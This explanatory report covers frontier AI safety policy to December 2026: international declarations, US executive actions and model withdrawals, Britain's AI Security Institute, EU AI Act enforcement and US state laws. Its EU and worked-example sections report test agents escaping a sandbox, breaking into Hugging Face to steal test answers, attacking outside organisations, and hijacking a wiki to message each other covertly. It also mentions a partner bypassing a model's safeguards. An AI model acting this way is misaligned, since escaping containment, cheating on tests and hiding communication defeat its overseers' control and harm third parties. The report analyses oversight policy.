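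OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris declaration, but Google and Meta did not. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part without signing, and China did not sign either. Accounts differ on which governments signed. Stanciuc counted six: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The British government's own account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), records that Prime Minister Andy Burnham took part in the meeting but does not mention a signature.

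CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call was too weak. There are no shared limits on risk, so each developer can still decide how dangerous a model may be. The signatories promised only to explore whether governments need a standing mechanism for cooperation after incidents.

| Text | United States | China | Britain | Severe frontier risks in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
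| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Cyberattacks, biotechnology, problems of control |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Refused | None named |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | None named |
| Finland-Norway call, September 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent at first | Systems that evade tests and break into real networks |
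| Paris Call, November 2026 | Absent | Absent | Accounts differ | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control |

From 2025 on, the two countries with the most advanced AI industries both signed the New Delhi text, which named no severe risks, but neither signed any of the texts in the table that did. The governments that signed the stronger texts may be sincerely concerned, but they also have far fewer frontier developers to regulate, which made their concern easier to express.

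Britain now wants to bring the two powers back in. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails: people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should be kept out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

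The G20 includes both the United States and China, unlike the group that signed the Paris Call. But it works by consensus, so either government could insist on a text as mild as New Delhi's. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in the series in Geneva in 2027.

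## National policy in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain, which both refused to sign the Paris statement, also changed their policies at home. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute days after the Paris summit, but the institute continued its work on weapons and cyberattacks. The United States revoked its main federal order on AI safety in January 2025, and in June 2026 it forced a developer to withdraw two of its most capable models.

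### Repeal and renaming in Washington

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had signed it two days before the Bletchley summit. It gave federal agencies many instructions and required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order contained only two main categories of regulation, covering AI and cloud companies. The repeal therefore ended a real but narrow duty, and the order had never given officials a general power to stop a release.

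On 3 June 2025, about four months after the repeal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) includes his complaint that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but it also lists tasks for CAISI, several of which continue the old institute's work. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security. Its staff are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

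Other tasks serve competition with rivals. CAISI assesses foreign AI systems, looks for backdoors in them, and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The list does not include loss of control. The word "demonstrable" may help explain why, since it is easier to show that a model finds software flaws than to show that a future model would resist correction.

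Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" in a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". He also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised to free innovators from standards while holding them to national security standards. The two assessments are compatible, because the testing programme continued but the same office now had to promote the industry it tested.

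### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The administration published its main AI strategy on 23 July 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), opens with a long section on deregulation. Agencies were to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding funding. The administration also ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, so that none would "unduly burden AI innovation". Two other measures do not deal with severe harm. Officials were to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risk, and federal agencies would buy language models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias".

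A later part of the plan deals with severe risks directly. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon help people to carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Since American models were the most advanced, officials reasoned, the dangers they found in them would be a preview of what adversaries would have later. CAISI was to test frontier models with their developers and recruit leading researchers. The plan also called for a military research programme on three problems:

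- interpretability, which means working out why a model produces a given output;
- control, which means keeping a system within the limits its operators set;
- robustness against people who try to make a model fail.

The planners justified this research by arguing that frontier systems are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake, because their inner workings are poorly understood. Safety researchers want the same knowledge for other reasons. The plan's firmest measure, on biosecurity, would require laboratories with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The government would enforce this requirement rather than rely on the laboratories' assurances. The plan placed no comparable duty on AI developers.

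So the plan supported research and testing while opposing regulation. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock thought the administration's conduct had been worse than this suggests. He wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to work against such laws (Baker Botts, *March 2026*).

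### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in AI policy from this announcement and thinks the shift was most visible among Trump's officials.

The shift caused arguments inside the administration. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the administration called off a first version of a new executive order at the last minute, when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days of access to a model before release. The final version gives up to 30 days, which A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity*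 describes as a compromise between officials concerned with national security and those opposed to regulation. Trump signed it on 2 June with no public ceremony.

The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The scheme for frontier models works as follows:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberspace.
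2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask whether a model under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of important infrastructure can repair their systems early.

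Each step is voluntary for the developer, and under a separate clause nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing or permits. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models and called such oversight government overreach. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have gone further, because the order invokes no statute that would support a permit system and courts would have blocked one.

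Trump's scheme is optional and covers access to the model itself, whereas the Biden scheme he had repealed 17 months earlier required reports on tests. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* nonetheless treats the two as nearly the same. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the new order a sturdier foundation, because a government with its own benchmark can measure when a model has become dangerous. But the benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceived its operators, would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at cyberattacks.

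The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out further gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define the covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The service also saw a continuing shift from "AI safety", such as aligning models with human values, to "AI security", such as protecting systems from attack.

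### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model for general use with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

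In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains the probable legal basis, which the government had not made public. American export rules cover technical information as well as goods. Giving controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The department can also send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public consultation that new rules normally need. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

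How well the law fits depends on what exactly the government was controlling. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- **The model's weights,** the numbers that make up the trained model. They fit the export rules best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect its foreign employees and hardly touch ordinary users.
- **Dangerous outputs,** such as instructions for a cyberattack. These might count as controlled information, though a ban on all foreign users would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters did not work.
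- **Any use of the model over the internet.** Export law has not traditionally covered foreign access to American online services. The House had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend it that far.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also concluded that the export rules fit poorly. A Biden-era rule would have added model weights to the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

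The facts were also in dispute. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyberweapon. He said the government acted only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

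Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, after trying to limit military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models from other companies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that officials were probably motivated more by a desire to hurt the company than by fear of the model. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, presented the controls as a way to keep the models from adversaries such as China. Both motives could have played a part. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found too dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic became the first target of such a power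 before Congress had written any protections.

### Licensing without a licence law

Fable and Mythos returned on 1 July. By then the government had intervened in a second release. On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, at what it said was the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

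Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though none does alone. In his view the administration now sets standards, decides who gets early access and says when a product may go on sale, as a licensing authority would. He considers the voluntary scheme voluntary "in name only" because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. He grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another president might have done the same. He objects mainly to secret and unchecked power. A president could, for example, give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company whose rival he had invested in.

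Support for this view goes well beyond the administration's usual opponents. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation recalls calling the June order an involuntary approval system from the start, and sees the two interventions as proof. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes company-by-company decisions without clear rules.

The argument has a weak point in its account of cause. The June letter cannot have punished Anthropic for staying out of the voluntary framework, because officials did not finish the framework until early August. There is also no direct proof that OpenAI complied out of fear. The stronger evidence is that twice in one month, a company did not offer a finished frontier model to the public as planned because the government had objected. A developer planning its next release would have to expect that this could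 happen again, whatever the order says about permits.

The framework stayed secret. De Mooy (2026) asked for details in August in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Two months later, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models it covers or who may read it. His Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, also asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. This matters to Britain because its institute tests American models by agreement with their developers.

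White House policy has since extended beyond cyberattacks. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). In early December the force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

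Congress could give these interventions a legal basis, but had not done so by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives.

The oldest of the main proposals on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office, they presented it as a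 national framework based on risk. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, and overrode some new state laws. Trahan later revised the bill.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her revision with two proposals from the first week of December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

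| Proposal | Sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | The least prescriptive; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | A full licensing system, with approval required before each advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions; a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

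Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. It would also bind every developer to that practice, unlike a private request to one company. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

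The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has acted under its existing powers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could punish a company for misleading customers about its safeguards, but it has no general authority to decide how safe a frontier model must be. Still, its investigation of the two leading American developers over safety is a shift from July 2025, when the administration wanted to make sure that the agency's older cases did not burden AI companies.

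### Britain's AI Security Institute

British policy changed less. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's planned research subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and the institute would cooperate more closely with defence and intelligence bodies. It would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that its work "won't change".

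When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the institute's brief ranged from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI. The renamed institute dropped social harms from its brief but kept the severe risks. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* went further and said the institute would now be dedicated to countering cyber threats, but the official remit is much broader than that. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

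Ten days after the renaming, Kyle explained the decision to Parliament. In his statement, in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he cited the International AI Safety Report and warned that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He said that Britain must not ignore such risks and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. He also wanted it to test open and closed models from every country. The British mandate thus still included loss of control, which the American list of the same year omitted.

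The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* raised a different objection. AI Now took the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence, and warned that such systems have security weaknesses. An institute that helps the armed forces adopt AI might find it harder to advise them against a particular model. A similar tension arose with industry when, on the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement on using AI in public services with Anthropic, whose models the British institute also tests.

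Britain retreated further on legislation. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative programme. No bill had appeared when Kyle renamed the institute, and he did not mention one in his statement to Parliament. In June 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the legislation by at least a year in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The delay left the institute dependent on developers' consent.

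### Abandonment or national security

One reading of this record is that both governments abandoned safety and called what little remained "security" because that sounded more respectable. The other is that frontier safety survived because officials moved it into national security, where politicians who disliked regulation would still fund it.

The second reading fits Britain much better. The institute kept its work on catastrophic misuse and on risks from the models themselves. Britain failed to pass a law it had promised, but that failure did not remove any existing protection.

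Between January 2025 and April 2026, the US federal government removed its main duty on frontier developers, opposed state attempts to create new ones, and kept only voluntary testing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes this as a dramatic political change, followed by renewed attention to risk as models improved. An observer at the time could fairly say that Washington had stopped trying to constrain frontier developers, though not that it had abandoned AI safety, because CAISI and the research plans continued. That changed after April 2026, when the government delayed one model, forced the withdrawal of two others, and demanded outside auditors. Conner considers Biden's regulations small by comparison.

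National security is nevertheless a narrow basis for frontier safety. It gave American officials a strong reason to act on hacking, because foreign enemies could immediately use a model for it, but a weaker reason to prepare for a model escaping its developer's control. It also encourages secrecy, since the NSA has good reasons to classify a test that would show attackers which models are most useful to them. But if the threshold is secret, nobody outside the government can check whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or because they disliked its developer.

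## Frontier AI rules in the European Union and US states

The European Union and three American states have written frontier AI safety into law, with deadlines and fines. California's law took effect in January 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules in August 2026, and most of the New York and Illinois rules begin to apply in January 2027. These laws are the strongest evidence against the premise that Western governments gave up on frontier safety after 2024. The EU's rules are much stronger than the states', because EU officials can order a model off the market, whereas the state laws mainly require developers to publish their own safety plans and follow them.

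### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", have further duties.

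A model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic) to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to the category, for instance because of its capabilities or number of users.

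Providers of these models have four extra duties:

1. Evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce the systemic risks it could cause.
3. Report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay".
4. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

These are largely the risks that worried the Bletchley signatories. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

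### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in general terms. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to fill in the details, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, five months after the Paris summit. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, and a much longer safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework explaining how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must examine its models for weapons assistance, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and in most cases let outside evaluators test them. By the time it releases a model, it must send the AI Office a report on what it found and which safeguards it chose.

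Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show this some other way. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

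The Code is more detailed than the promises several of these companies made in Seoul, and it has a binding law behind it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not punish a provider that ignored its duties. That changed on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the powers that the Commission now exercises through the AI Office:

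- It can demand documents and information from a provider.
- It can evaluate a model, or have others evaluate it, and demand access for that purpose.
- It can order a provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.
- It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of 30 billion euros would therefore risk a fine of up to 900 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

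According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office said its preferred first tool was "technical compliance dialogues," which might intensify after August. The Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with a company before ordering it to act. The company can offer commitments during that dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding.

Events that summer tested the new powers almost at once. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its internal tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

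The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes two sets. In the first, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. In the second, selected developers of advanced models had to explain how they protect models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor models after release. Commissioner Virkkunen said the security questions did not go to every provider because her officials were already in close dialogue with some of them.

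On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about a different case, in which its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to message each other. A spokesman would not say when the report arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the incident happened in the spring, which raises the question of whether OpenAI reported it without undue delay. Four days later the same spokesman said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

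The two companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 9 October its panel of 60 independent scientists held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself. The next month the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

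Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Four months after gaining its powers under the EU's frontier safety law, the Commission had asked both companies many questions but had not yet opened a case against either. American officials had forced two models off the market even though they had no such law.

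### Can the AI Office do the job?

One legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules, though he considers it the most consequential AI security incident so far. Bloomberg's sources thought it could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The breach involved two models, and the exemption fits the unreleased one better than GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 to partners in June. If the Commission loses the argument over the exemption, European law will be weakest during internal testing, when developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

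Staffing is another problem. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported in June 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. A month later, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Either number is small compared with the staff of the companies the office supervises. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office does have some outside help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which by September had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

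A small staff matters more because much of the system relies on what developers report about themselves. In November, Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders asking for the means to check what companies report, including how much computing power they used and what their evaluations found. The groups also wanted the Commission to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

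### The liability directive and the Digital Omnibus

The EU did retreat on other parts of its AI policy. In the week of the Paris summit, the Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped people harmed by AI to sue, by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Dropping it weakened one incentive for developers to be careful but removed no duty to test a model. Victims will also be able to seek compensation under a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and must be put into national law by member states by 9 December 2026.

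The second retreat was the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the European Parliament adopted in June 2026. It delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems. The Act uses this term for systems with sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan, regardless of how powerful the underlying model is.

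| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
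| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |

The delayed rules mostly protect consumers, workers and applicants. Some also cover AI that controls parts of critical infrastructure, where a failure could kill people, so the delay has some bearing on severe harm. But the Omnibus does not prove that Europe gave up frontier safety, because the delayed rules and the frontier safety rules are separate parts of the same law. Critics of regulation were also dissatisfied. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", since the Omnibus mainly gave Brussels more time.

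### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier safety law, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, failed when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. Developers would have had to set up a safety programme before training began and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost regardless of how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

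Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose a better approach (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, focused on transparency and left out the shutdown requirement. The state senate passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none, and Newsom signed the final one on 29 September 2025, seven months after Vance's speech in Paris. Most of the leading American developers are based in California.

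The law directly addresses frontier safety. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

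California requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they test for such risks, when they consider a model dangerous and what they do then. The framework must also cover models used only internally. The state does not decide how safe a model must be, but a developer that breaks its own published rules breaks the law. This gives legal force in California to promises much like those that companies made in Seoul. A company may loosen its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law also protects employees who assess these risks and want to warn the authorities.

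### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill was not specific enough and signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to changes. She approved the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the law into line with California's. They removed the ban on unsafe releases, but New York set shorter deadlines and created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules.

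Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It resembles the other two but adds a yearly audit by an independent firm with no financial interest in the developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model among the states.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
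|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds | Closely follows the same thresholds |
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework; a report with each new model that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the yearly audit |
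| Incident deadlines | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours in some cases |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each further violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Civil penalties, including $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
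| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027; yearly audits from 1 January 2028 |

The states' threshold for computing power is ten times the EU's. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the EU's threshold but below the states'. The penalties also differ widely. A state fine of $1 million is trivial for a company that earns billions, so the state laws probably depend more on publicity, whistleblowers and the risk of lawsuits than on fines.

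None of the three states can block a model it considers too dangerous, so their laws are weaker than the EU Act and weaker than SB 1047 would have been. The laws still created duties that no American developer had in 2024, when the West was supposedly leading on safety.

### Preemption

Opponents of state regulation have tried to override these laws through preemption, in which a federal rule displaces state laws. They argue that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules, and that a few large states should not set policy for the whole country. Supporters of the state laws reply that Congress has passed nothing to replace them. According to Capitol News Illinois, Pritzker made that argument when he signed the Illinois act, and blamed the influence of companies that profit from having no regulation.

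In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to save the moratorium by softening it and tying it to federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill failed that winter.

Trump then acted on his own, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order also set up a Justice Department team to sue states and directed officials to look for ways to withhold funds. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order. The administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts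 with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or persuade Congress to pass a new statute.

The order did not stop New York or Illinois. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois enacted its law seven months after that. Both states copied California, which weakened the complaint about conflicting rules, at least for frontier models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three laws amount to "essentially a national framework". MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, had suggested that matching laws might also better withstand a federal challenge.

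Congress had not overridden the state laws by early December 2026, and the three main frontier AI proposals then before it would have left stronger state laws in force. In November the Democrats won both chambers, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. This makes broad preemption less likely from January 2027, though a future Congress could agree to it in exchange for a federal safety law. California's legislators allowed for that possibility in SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it and lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state accepts as at least as strict.

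### After a serious incident: a worked example

The Hugging Face breach shows what these laws require in practice. OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Nobody was physically hurt, and the financial damage was limited.

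Suppose the same thing happens in February 2027 to a large American developer that sells its models in Europe, has signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, and operates in all three states.

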